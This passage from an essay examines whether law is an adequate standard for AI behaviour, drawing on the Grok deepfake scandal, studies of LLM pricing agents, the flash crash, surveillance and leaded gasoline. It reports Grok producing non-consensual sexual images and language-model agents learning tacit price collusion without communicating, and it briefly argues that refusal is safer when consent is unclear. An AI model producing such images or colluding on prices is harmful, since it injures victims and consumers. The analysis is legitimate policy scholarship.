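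X's response to the scandal shows how a company can use the law as its standard. According to DW, X announced on January 14 that it had stopped all users from using the Grok account to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. But it said it would block users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

This kind of block normally depends on where the user is, so someone in a country with no such law could still make a picture of a woman in London. She would be just as humiliated as if her neighbor had made it.

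The restrictions also worked badly. InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting, says that in February Grok was still producing such images even when users told it that the people shown had not consented. It also reports that lawyers for Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament who is suing xAI, allege that Grok's instructions prohibited helping with crimes but also stated that there were no limits on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. If the allegation is right, xAI deliberately made the law Grok's only limit on this kind of content.

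Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12, but said three weeks later that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service (Ofcom, 2026). The Online Safety Act mostly covers what users share with each other and what they find through search, so the same picture could fall inside or outside the Act depending on where the user typed the request. The investigation into X was still open on October 14, with no provisional finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

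The new English offense is also aimed at people who make or request images. In a letter quoted by the law firm Mills & Reeve, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised a further law to cover companies that supply the tools.

### Eight years and twenty models

England took 8.2 years after the first deepfakes appeared to ban making them. AI companies release new models every few months. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and Grok 4.1 in November, an average of about four and a half months apart. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and three successors by February 2026, an average of just under three months apart. At xAI's pace, a company would release more than twenty models in 8.2 years. xAI released two in the 232 days between the ban's royal assent and the day it took effect.

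This comparison makes the law look somewhat worse than it is. Most new models don't raise a new legal question, and a ban on sexual fakes applies whichever model makes them. The biggest change between 2017 and 2026 was that these fakes became easier to make. The first face-swaps required many pictures of the victim, a powerful computer and a lot of patience. By January 2026, a single photograph and a one-line request were enough. The gap in the law, which had at first mainly endangered celebrities, now endangered anyone with a picture online.

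A lack of political urgency seems to explain this delay better than Collingridge's dilemma does. Legislators had good reason to expect the harm by 2018, and the British government needed only about three weeks to bring the creation offense into force once it decided to. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, a law firm's note, says that some people had accused the government of delaying and that the Grok controversy prompted it to act. This is a problem for relying on the law alone, since a government that waits for a scandal will act after many people have already been hurt.

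### Do older, broader laws fill the gap?

The timeline covers only laws about sexual images, and defenders can fairly object that other laws applied all along. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the common law's general-purpose tools can already govern new technologies, including online deepfakes. Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care, whatever machine they are using. Fraud law covers lies told for gain, and product liability law covers defective goods. Legislators don't have to amend any of these laws when a company releases a new model.

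Fraud law hardly applies to sexual fakes, because the people who make them usually aren't tricking anyone out of money and may openly call them fake. Negligence is more promising, but courts are often reluctant to award damages for distress without physical injury. Product liability developed around physical goods that injure people, and courts are still working out how far it extends to software.

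Privacy and data protection law fit deepfakes better. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU, covers photographs of identifiable people. It took effect in May 2018, less than six months after the first deepfakes became news, so on paper a broad standard was available almost immediately.

In practice it took much longer, because somebody had to bring a case. Although the broad standard arrived within six months, Asato did not sue xAI until June 2026, more than eight years after the first deepfakes. She sued for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Users had made sexualized images of her with Grok after she criticized Musk and the chatbot. She says one video showed her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports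 that she then asked the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" against further images. InternetUA reports that, according to her lawyers, this is the first time anyone has applied privacy law directly to an AI developer. In late October, Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) still described the case as a test of how the law applies.

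The defenders' strongest point is that an AI, unlike a victim seeking compensation, doesn't have to wait for a court. A reasonable person clearly wouldn't make a sexual picture of a stranger without her consent, so a model that applied the standard of reasonable care could have refused such requests before any legislature had mentioned deepfakes.

Until courts have ruled on similar cases, deciding what is "reasonable" looks a lot like value-alignment. It also lacks some of the precision and democratic authority that were supposed to make the law better than a developer's own values. A developer who wanted to allow the pictures could read the same standard more narrowly and point out that no court had disagreed.

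Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that agents that obey existing laws may still produce "socially noxious outcomes", because legislators wrote those laws for humans. Part of that worry is about scale, which is a separate problem.

Better drafting can help. The English sharing offense of 2024 covers anything that appears to be a photograph, whatever software made it. Bennett Moses nevertheless doubts that careful wording can keep statutes effective as technology changes, and wants courts, agencies and law reform bodies to share the work. For example, leaving swimwear out of the rules on intimate images made some sense when most of those images were real photographs, because a woman photographed in a bikini had usually chosen to wear it in front of other people. A woman whom Grok puts in a bikini made no such choice, so the reason for the exclusion doesn't apply to her, even though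 its wording is still clear.

### Is it better to wait?

Some scholars think slow law has advantages. *Law Proofing the Future* describes a pattern in which new inventions provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established companies and discourages experiments. Fairfield describes a similar view, that lawyers and judges must often wait years for a technology to mature because making law too early would be a mistake.

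Lawmakers sometimes have good reason to wait. Suppose Parliament had responded to the first deepfakes in 2018 by banning face-swapping software. The ban would have restricted film studios and satirists, but it might not have covered Grok, which can redraw a woman's clothes without changing her face. Parliament might then have taken years to correct the mistake.

But this argument is about statutes, and it doesn't follow that an AI should do whatever people ask until one is passed. A bad statute binds everyone and is hard to repeal, whereas a developer can change an instruction to its own model in days, as X partly did in January. Collingridge himself advised keeping options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct, and a provisional rule for a chatbot fits that advice well.

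Marchant reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks governments often enact binding law before people understand and agree on the problem, but that it is irresponsible simply to wait. In the meantime, he recommends "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that courts cannot directly enforce. Soft law can still have force. For instance, top journals require scientists to show that they have followed agreed standards before publishing their stem cell research.

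Soft law for AI has a weaker record. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 programs and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure promises were kept. Marchant also expects companies to resist guidelines that would cost them money. For example, five months after X announced its restrictions on Grok, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform.

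A developer's provisional rule can also be wrong. If an AI system refuses to show any real person in swimwear, a woman can't use it to edit her own holiday photographs, and a shop can't use it to retouch pictures of models who have agreed. A rule requiring the consent of the person shown would be better, though a chatbot can't easily check whether a user is telling the truth about it. When it can't tell, refusing is usually safer, because nobody can reliably get a fake nude back once strangers have copied it, whereas the shop can use other software and the developer can improve the rule later.

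## Can many lawful acts add up to a catastrophe?

Even up-to-date law can miss a harm, because it mostly judges acts one at a time. A court asks whether a particular driver was careless or a particular seller lied. When legislators set a threshold, they usually have a rough idea of how many people will come near it, how fast they can act, and how likely they are to act together.

AI agents can cause aggregate harm, which is serious harm produced by many acts that are each lawful. A company can run a million copies of one agent, each copy can act in a fraction of a second, and the copies tend to make the same choice because they are the same model. Kolt warns of agents, possibly billions of them, making rapid small decisions that are "individually benign but collectively destructive".

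### A million car chargers

Suppose that a million British households let an AI agent decide when to charge the family car. Cheap electricity begins at 00:30, so every agent starts charging at exactly that second. A home charger draws about 7 kilowatts, well within what an ordinary house may use. Suppose also, for now, that no law deals with charging times.

1,000,000 × 7 kilowatts = 7 gigawatts

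In August 2019, after a lightning strike, Britain lost about 1.9 gigawatts of generation within a couple of minutes. Automatic systems cut off about 1.1 million customers to protect the rest of the grid. A sudden jump in demand strains a grid in much the same way as a sudden loss of supply. The agents' jump would be almost four times as large as the 2019 loss and would arrive within a second.

Each agent causes one millionth of the surge. If any one household had waited until morning, the blackout would have been just as bad. A million people would probably have spread the load, since some would have forgotten, fallen asleep or never noticed the tariff.

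### The harmless torturers

Philosophers have argued about cases like this since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Parfit's story, each of a thousand torturers used to inflict severe pain on one victim. Now each presses a button that raises the current on all thousand victims by too little for anyone to feel. The victims end up in the same agony, but, as the New Statesman puts it, no torturer has made a perceptible difference to any of them.

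Parfit thought the torturers still act wrongly. On his principle, an act that harms no one can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky objects that this doesn't explain which acts belong to the set. A torturer can say that pressing the button made no difference, so it was not one of the acts that did the harm. Other philosophers say that people share responsibility when they intend to take part in a joint project. That may explain why the torturers are responsible, but as Nefsky notes, drivers aren't trying to contribute to a joint project of damaging the climate. The charging agents aren't trying to cause a blackout either.

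Elga (2023) answers the torturer more directly in *Against the no-difference argument*. The paper considers a single victim and a machine with levels from 0 to 1,000, where nobody can feel the difference between one level and the next. One lottery picks a level at random from 0 to 999, and a second picks one from 1 to 1,000. The second lottery moves every possible result up by one level. So if one extra level never makes the victim worse off, and acts that are certain not to make anyone worse off are permissible, then swapping the first lottery for the second is permissible.

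But levels 1 to 999 are equally likely in both lotteries. The only change is that a one-in-a-thousand chance of no discomfort has become a one-in-a-thousand chance of horrible discomfort, which is worse for the victim. So at least one of the two assumptions must be false. Either some of the steps do make the victim worse off, though the victim can't tell, or an act can be wrong even when it is certain to make nobody worse off.

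Elga doesn't address a different excuse, that each act has too small a chance of mattering. Regulators already handle small chances by multiplying them by the number of people exposed. If a chemical gives each of 300 million people an extra one-in-a-million risk of fatal cancer, regulators expect about 300 deaths, although nobody could notice the change in their own risk. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that this kind of probabilistic risk assessment handles supposedly imperceptible effects better than Parfit's approach.

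The puzzle is also easier for AI agents than for Parfit's torturers, at least when the agents share a developer. The thousand torturers each make their own decision, while the charging agents all follow one design. Whoever decided how the model responds to a cheap tariff decided for all million households, and can't claim that the decision made no difference. An agent that checks only whether its own act is legal will never detect the combined harm, because each act is legal on its own.

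### Prices that nobody agreed on

In most countries, sellers break antitrust law if they agree to keep prices high, but usually not if they watch each other and separately decide not to cut prices, even if their customers pay the same.

Two people own petrol stations on opposite sides of a road. If one cuts the price, the other sees the sign and matches it within the hour, so the first gains few customers and earns less on every litre. Both may learn not to cut prices. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes, and these owners have not made one.

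In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple software could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to cooperate. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running score of how much profit each one earns. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, which raised doubts about whether this could happen in a real market.

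Language models don't need that practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two pricing agents in a similar market and told each one, in everyday language, to maximize its firm's long-term profit. The agents saw each other's past prices and their own sales, but they couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them that their rival was a computer. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. In the latest version of the paper, the result also holds for GPT-5.2.

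Small changes in the prompt had large effects. When it repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, profits came close to those of a monopoly. When it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also rewound some sessions and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that reasoning about price wars helped cause the high prices.

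Even after banning certain prompts, a regulator couldn't tell whether a pricing agent was safe just by reading its prompt and testing its model, because prices also depend on the agent's design and its competitors. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested a market in which the cheaper seller wins every customer, which should make competition fierce. Agents that saw the raw price history and named a new price every round kept prices high when they played each other. Agents that saw a summary of past results, and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from, drifted toward the competitive level. When the researchers mixed different designs, one agent sometimes set a high price and the other made money by charging slightly less, which could leave both prices well above cost.

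There is also some evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes research on German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

A law-following agent in the Fish experiments would have had nothing to refuse. Kolt and colleagues suggest that legal alignment could discourage AI systems from fixing prices together, but only if the law targets the conduct that causes the concern. The law generally doesn't target price increases that happen without an agreement. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that a cartel of pricing bots may be visible only when someone looks at all their outputs together, and that a court may then find no mind to examine for intent and no communication to trace.

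The best-known American lawsuits about pricing software haven't settled this. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice alleged that RealPage and competing landlords had agreed to share confidential lease data and to use software they knew was designed to align their prices (*Competitive Impact Statement*, 2025). Under the settlement, RealPage generally can't use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, and can train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old.

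RealPage paid no damages in that case and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025). The court approved the settlement on May 18, 2026 (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). Renters had sued separately, and their settlements created a fund of $359,925,000 (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court in Tennessee approved those settlements in a filing of October 15. Because the parties settled, neither court ruled on whether RealPage and the landlords who settled had broken the law.

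RealPage is a poor example of lawful harm, since the plaintiffs argued that the conduct was illegal and won money and restrictions. The settlement with the government is more useful because it still lets RealPage's software use public data and a landlord's own records. The agents in the Fish experiments had only their rival's visible prices and their own sales, so they could have followed the settlement's main rule about data and still reached high prices.

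### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points, much of that within a few minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. Shares in some large companies briefly sold for a cent.

In a joint report that September, US regulators traced the start of the crash to a mutual fund company that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. Its algorithm aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the market's volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their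 combined holdings by only about 200. Futures prices stopped falling after an exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading for five seconds.

Prosecutors charged nobody over the mutual fund's sale. It is legal for a company to sell a large number of contracts quickly, and for a trader to sell what it has just bought.

Five years later, US prosecutors did charge Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader. He had placed large orders that he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply and demand, a practice called "spoofing". In 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. His orders added to the selling pressure on May 6, but economists dispute how much they mattered, and he had switched off his program shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

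A law-following agent would have refused to place Sarao's fake orders, and that refusal might have made the crash somewhat smaller. But it would still have carried out the mutual fund's sale and kept trading with the other programs as prices collapsed.

### From public facts to mass surveillance

American police have long been free to follow a car on public roads. But following one car day and night for a month takes a large team of officers, so they rarely did it.

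In *United States v. Jones* (2012), investigators attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's Jeep and recorded its movements for 28 days. The Supreme Court ruled against the government, and the main opinion relied on the investigators' physical interference with the car. But five of the nine justices, in separate opinions, suggested that long-term tracking could itself invade privacy, even though anyone could have watched each trip. Lawyers call this the "mosaic" theory, because trips that show very little individually may together show a person's religion, illnesses and love affairs. Justice Alito observed that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy had been practical ones.

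The Supreme Court took the reasoning further in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Without a warrant, the police had obtained almost 13,000 location points from a man's phone company, covering 127 days. The Court held, five to four, that they needed one.

Under American constitutional law, courts can therefore judge the combined effect of many acts as well as each act alone. But this protection restrains governments, not private companies. *Carpenter* also concerned records that the police had forced a phone company to hand over, and the Court did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar records from a data broker.

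AI agents remove most of the practical protection that remained, which was the labor needed to combine lawfully obtained data about many people. If an analyst needs one hour to combine a person's purchased location data with their public posts and property records, doing this for a city of a million people would take about 500 years of full-time work. If an agent can do it for ten cents a person, the whole city would cost $100,000. Anthropic raised this worry about lawfully purchased data in its 2026 dispute with the US Defense Department.

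An agent that checked each data purchase and each search against American law might compile a file on everyone in a city without finding any step it should refuse. European data protection law would give it more reasons to stop, because that law covers combining personal data as well as collecting it.

### Losing influence one job at a time

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a much slower kind of aggregate harm in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

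People could lose influence over their government without any AI seizing power or disobeying an order. Suppose a company replaces its accountants with AI because this is cheaper. It breaks no law, and competitors that keep their human accountants lose business. The same happens to managers, journalists and civil servants. Eventually a government might collect most of its taxes from AI companies and do most of its work with AI. It would then lose little if its citizens went on strike. People could still vote, but they would have less to bargain with if the government began to ignore them. Those who controlled the AI could also use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make the change harder to reverse.

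There are good reasons to doubt this prediction. While their votes still matter, citizens could vote to tax AI companies and share the income. AI advisers might also help ordinary people understand politics and defend their interests. The main disagreement is whether votes and legal rights would keep their force once the people who hold them were no longer needed.

The case also differs from Parfit's because cheaper accounting benefits the company's customers, while the torturers' buttons do no good. It would be odd to call each replacement wrong, or to design an agent that refused to do bookkeeping because of what might happen to democracy. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the remedy has to come mainly from laws and institutions rather than from each agent's conscience. But a developer can't answer this problem by saying that its agents are safe because they obey the law.

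### Laws that already regulate totals

Defenders of the law can reply that legislators dealt with small harms that add up long before AI. Antitrust authorities can block a merger because of its effect on a whole market, even if neither company has done anything wrong. It is also a crime in the United States to split a cash deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report that banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. Kolt acknowledges that human law has had to deal with systemic harm from corporations and governments for centuries, though he calls its record mixed.

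Some of these laws turn a total that nobody can see into a simple rule for each participant.

| Law | Total that matters | What each participant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| US Clean Water Act | Pollution that a river can absorb in a day | Stay within the limit in its own permit |
| US acid rain program | Sulfur dioxide from power stations nationwide | Hold one allowance for each ton it emits |
| US stock market rules | A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index in one day | Stop trading for 15 minutes (with an exception late in the day) |
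| British rules on home car chargers | Sudden changes in electricity demand | Wait for a random time before charging |

The last rule deals with the million chargers. Since 2022, new home chargers in Great Britain have had to include a random delay, normally of up to ten minutes, which works without any charger needing data on how many others there are. The delay spreads a surge of 7 gigawatts over ten minutes, so demand rises by about 12 megawatts a second. That is still steep, but it gives power stations time to respond.

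The reply is strong once a regulator has noticed the problem and can measure it, but weaker before then, because an agent that follows the law has no reason to add a random delay until a rule requires one. US regulators introduced new pauses in trading for individual shares about a month after the flash crash, which was fast but too late for people who had sold at the bottom.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest that existing human-oriented laws could act as a "throttle" on the speed and scale of AI, giving people time to monitor it and step in. This could work where the law requires a signature, a hearing or a waiting period, but most of the acts above require none of these.

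### What a law about AI agents would need to know

Regulators can sometimes avoid counting agents. An electricity grid operator cares how many kilowatts are requested, whether by one agent or a thousand. But if a law gives each agent a share of something, a company can get more shares by running more copies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether copies that start out identical are one agent or many, and argues that the law must connect each AI's actions to the people best able to control it. It would usually be sensible for a law about totals to give the share to the company or household and make all its agents draw on it, much as the rule against splitting deposits applies to the person rather than to each deposit.

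The law also has to define where the harm begins. Engineers can calculate how large a surge a power grid can take, but there is no agreed unit for measuring surveillance or a citizen's influence over the government. A limit that works for one agent alone may also fail when that agent interacts with others, as happened in the mixed markets that Bichler and colleagues tested.

An agent may be able to follow a rule about a total it can't see. In some cases it could look for a local sign of the total. For example, when demand for electricity exceeds supply, the frequency of the current falls below 50 cycles a second, and a device can measure this from any socket in the country. An agent could also ask what would happen if every copy of itself acted the same way. This is fairly realistic for an AI, because many copies probably are receiving the same request. The agent won't know how many, but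 its developer may be able to count them. The developer can't count the copies of a rival's model, or all the copies of its own model if it has published it for anyone to download.

Pricing agents have a harder problem. To follow the rule "don't charge more than you would in a competitive market", an agent would usually have to guess the competitive price, because it doesn't know its rivals' costs. If it guessed too low, it would lose its owner money without benefiting competition. Regulators might do better to restrict how companies set up their pricing agents, for example by limiting which of their rivals' past prices the agents can see. Even then, regulators would have to test each design against the other agents in the market, since an agent that competes hard against copies of itself may not compete hard against a different agent.

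## What do law-abiding corporations show about the law as a standard?

Car exhaust is another aggregate harm, and American companies legally sold leaded gasoline, which added lead to the exhaust, for some seventy years. Critics of a legal floor cite cases like this because a corporation, like an AI agent, is an artificial actor that people create, give a goal and expect to obey the law. Defenders of the floor also cite corporations as evidence that lawmakers can build obedience into an artificial actor.

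O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law makes corporations law-following by design. States grant charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law. Directors breach their duty of good faith if they deliberately have the company break the law, and they must also watch for lawbreaking by its staff. O'Keefe and colleagues reason that legislatures, which don't rely on fines alone to control corporations, shouldn't rely on lawsuits alone to control AI agents.

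Both sides could be right. Directors' duties may make companies more obedient, and obedient companies may still do great harm.

### Profit within the rules

Corporate managers must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, imagines a timber company that could make money by illegally clear-cutting a forest, even after paying the likely fines. Its managers may not do so. Frank Easterbrook, a judge, and Daniel Fischel, a law professor, argued in 1982 that managers should break some rules when it is profitable, except where the act is wrong in itself. Their ideal manager is much like the AI henchman. So far, no court or legislature has adopted their position, and corporate law supports defenders of the law as a standard.

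The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defense of seeking profit within the rules in a 1970 essay for the New York Times Magazine. He argued that executives work for the company's owners, who usually want to make as much money as possible. An executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's own interest requires is therefore using the owners' money for a public purpose. Friedman compared this to levying a tax without being elected.

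Defenders of law-following AI make a similar argument from legitimacy, and their loyal but law-abiding agent is much like Friedman's executive. But Friedman's rules went beyond the law, since they included "ethical custom" and ruled out deception, which is often legal.

Elhauge thinks that managers need more freedom than Friedman allowed, and that American law has always given it to them. If clear-cutting is legal but most people consider it irresponsible, managers can refuse to do it, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions. He suggests limiting the profits they can give up this way to about a tenth of the total.

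Elhauge's reason for wanting this freedom applies to AI as well. Even the best possible law leaves some harmful conduct legal, because a law broad enough to ban all of it would also ban a lot of useful conduct. Lawmakers can keep laws narrow and penalties low because guilt, embarrassment and the wish to be liked restrain most people where the law doesn't. His examples include tipping waiters and keeping promises that no court would enforce. Shareholders feel less of this pressure, because they seldom meet the people their company harms and often don't know what it is doing.

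This pressure may not affect an AI agent that considers only the law and its principal's wishes. Such an agent will cut the courier's tip in the grocery example, although most human customers wouldn't. If Elhauge is right, lawmakers left such things legal partly because they expected people to behave better than the law requires, and an agent that does only what the law requires will behave worse than most people.

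Social pressure can also make people behave worse. Elhauge concedes that it would in a racist society, but replies that the laws of such a society would probably be bad too.

### What the makers of leaded gasoline knew

In December 1921, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which let carmakers build more powerful ones. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), a history of the additive, reports that a penny's worth treated a gallon of gasoline. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated that the additive could earn about $36 million a year.

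Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. The Surgeon General then asked the chairman of DuPont, which was making the additive with GM, whether anyone had considered the danger to the public. In a reply quoted in *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), Midgley admitted that there were no experimental data, but predicted that the average street would have too little lead to detect. No law required him to test this before sales began in February 1923.

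GM also paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. The first contract left the Bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. But in 1924 the Bureau agreed to submit its manuscripts to GM for comment, and two months later it agreed that they would need approval from the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and its partners had set up to sell the additive. The Bureau avoided the word "lead" in its internal letters in case a newspaper got hold of them.

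That October, five of the 49 workers who processed the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others had symptoms such as tremors and hallucinations. A supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned sales. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau announced that the danger from lead in the streets seemed remote.

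At a federal conference in May 1925, Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God". The industry's main defense was that nothing else could reduce knocking. Kovarik shows from company records that industry leaders knew this was false. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking. Four months after the conference, Howard wrote privately that gasoline blended with benzene was "equal or superior" to leaded gasoline.

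Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee studied 252 men and concluded after only seven months that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to continue the research. The government didn't, and for about forty years scientists paid by the industry did most of the research.

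Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had told the conference that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the government noticed. Collingridge described this problem 55 years later, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Henderson wanted companies to prove that a substance like this was harmless before they sold it, but in practice its opponents had to prove that it was dangerous.

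### The phase-out

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about a thousand times the natural amount of lead. Five years later, Congress passed a law that required carmakers to make deep cuts in other exhaust gases. GM wanted to do this with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so the company that had introduced leaded gasoline now needed the unleaded kind. (It had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962.)

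In November 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refineries to reduce the average lead content of their gasoline to 1.7 grams per gallon by July 1975 and 0.6 grams by July 1978. Ethyl sued. A panel of judges threw out the rules in 1974, but the full appeals court restored them in 1976, ruling that the agency didn't have to prove actual harm before acting. In March 1985 the EPA announced that it would reduce the limit for leaded gasoline from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.10, starting in January 1986. A complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. The last country to use leaded gasoline in cars was Algeria, where stocks ran out in 2021, according to ZME Science (2022).

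### 824 million IQ points

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points. That is an average of 2.6 points per person, and 5.9 points for people born between 1966 and 1970.

They began with blood tests of 11,616 young children from national health surveys between 1976 and 2016. There were no such surveys before 1976, so they measured how children's blood lead had tracked the use of leaded gasoline from 1976 to 1993, and used this relationship to estimate levels back to 1940. They then divided the population into seven bands by childhood blood lead. For each band they calculated the loss, using an earlier analysis of children in several countries, and added up the results:

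IQ points lost = people in the band × blood lead at the band's midpoint × IQ points lost per unit of lead

The paper's total of 824,097,690 is much less certain than such an exact figure suggests. The people who lost the most were already too old to be included when the surveys of young children began, so their blood lead levels are estimates. Blood tests also detect lead from paint, pipes and food, although McFarland and colleagues describe gasoline as the dominant source until the late 1980s.

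The phase-out is good evidence that gasoline was a major source of the lead in people's blood. Kovarik reports that young American children averaged 16.5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood when unleaded pumps began to appear in the mid-1970s, and 3.6 by 1996. Other sources of lead were declining too, but blood lead levels also fell in many other countries as they phased out leaded gasoline.

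### How much of this was illegal?

Very little of it was illegal. A grand jury investigated the deaths in New Jersey and charged nobody. Companies could legally sell the fuel wherever no city or state had banned it, pay for government research, and demand a veto over the results.

The false claims about alternatives are the most doubtful part. Lying to a federal agency is now often a crime, but in 1925 the federal false-statements statute mainly covered attempts to cheat the government out of money or property. Congress broadened it in 1934.

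So an AI agent that ran GM's fuel business in 1925 and followed only the law could have sold leaded gasoline across most of the country. An agent that also had to be honest would have told the conference about benzene and alcohol. This might have changed the outcome, since the industry's defense depended on the claim that there was no alternative.

It is less clear that a developer's values would have stopped the sales. Most public health professionals at the conference opposed a ban without proof of harm, and a New York Times editorial had already called the case for abandoning the fuel sentimental. An AI trained on respectable opinion in 1925 would probably have approved of leaded gasoline. Henderson's rule would have done better, because it didn't require anyone to know how much damage the lead would do.

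Much more of the tobacco industry's conduct was illegal. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the main American cigarette makers had violated racketeering law by conspiring for decades to deceive the public about smoking and addiction. A law-following agent should have refused to help with that fraud, and some smokers would have quit, or never started, if the companies had told the truth. But the agent could have continued to sell cigarettes, which are still legal for adults and kill about 480,000 Americans a year.

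### How companies shape the rules they obey

A company that obeys the law may have helped to write it, since lobbying is legal in most democracies. Elhauge lists interest groups' influence among the reasons law falls short. Leo Strine, then a judge on Delaware's main business court, warned in a 2011 lecture that societies endanger the public interest when they forget that for-profit companies seek profit.

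The lead industry gained much of its influence by paying for research. Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl Corporation's medical director, maintained that the body could cope with lead below a certain threshold. His research put the threshold for clear symptoms in children at 60 micrograms per deciliter of blood, and for decades doctors used his figures to diagnose lead poisoning. American health officials now recommend action when a child's level reaches 3.5.

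Companies can also shape the law without lobbying or lying. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organizations it regulates. The process starts with a vague law, such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but didn't spell out what an employer had to do to comply. Employers wrote policies and set up complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended to other employers. Judges gradually came to treat these procedures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman and her colleagues studied about a thousand federal court opinions and reported in 2011 that this deference had grown over time.

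The same thing could happen to a law about law-following AI. Suppose a legislature requires developers to take reasonable care that their agents obey the law. The developers will design tests that their agents will pass. A judge with no better measure may accept a pass as reasonable care, even if the tests miss most of what matters. A company's internal review can also approve bad behavior, as when Meta's lawyers and chief ethicist approved guidelines that let its chatbots flirt with children.

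Kolt expects AI agents to shape the law more directly, because they will help write, interpret and enforce it, including the rules that govern them.

### How far does the comparison hold?

A corporation acts through people, and some of them have consciences, but in the leaded gasoline case this achieved less than one might hope. DuPont engineers visited the Standard Oil plant a month before the deaths and found its precautions "grossly inadequate", according to a confidential company report, but the plant kept running. The most effective resistance came from outsiders. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial disease, called GM's head of research a murderer to his face. Patterson lost research funding after he published his results.

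But the outsiders depended on people inside the company for information. When the New York Times asked a local editor why his paper hadn't reported a death at DuPont's lead plant, he said that the company suppressed such news and that whatever the paper printed came from the workers. If AI agents had run the plant, fewer people would have died making the additive, but there might have been nobody to talk to the press. An agent that kept its principal's secrets whenever the law allowed would have told the paper nothing. Human employees are a weak restraint on a company, but a company staffed by loyal agents might lose even that restraint. Copies of one model may not restrain each other much either, since they tend to make the same choices, as the pricing agents did.

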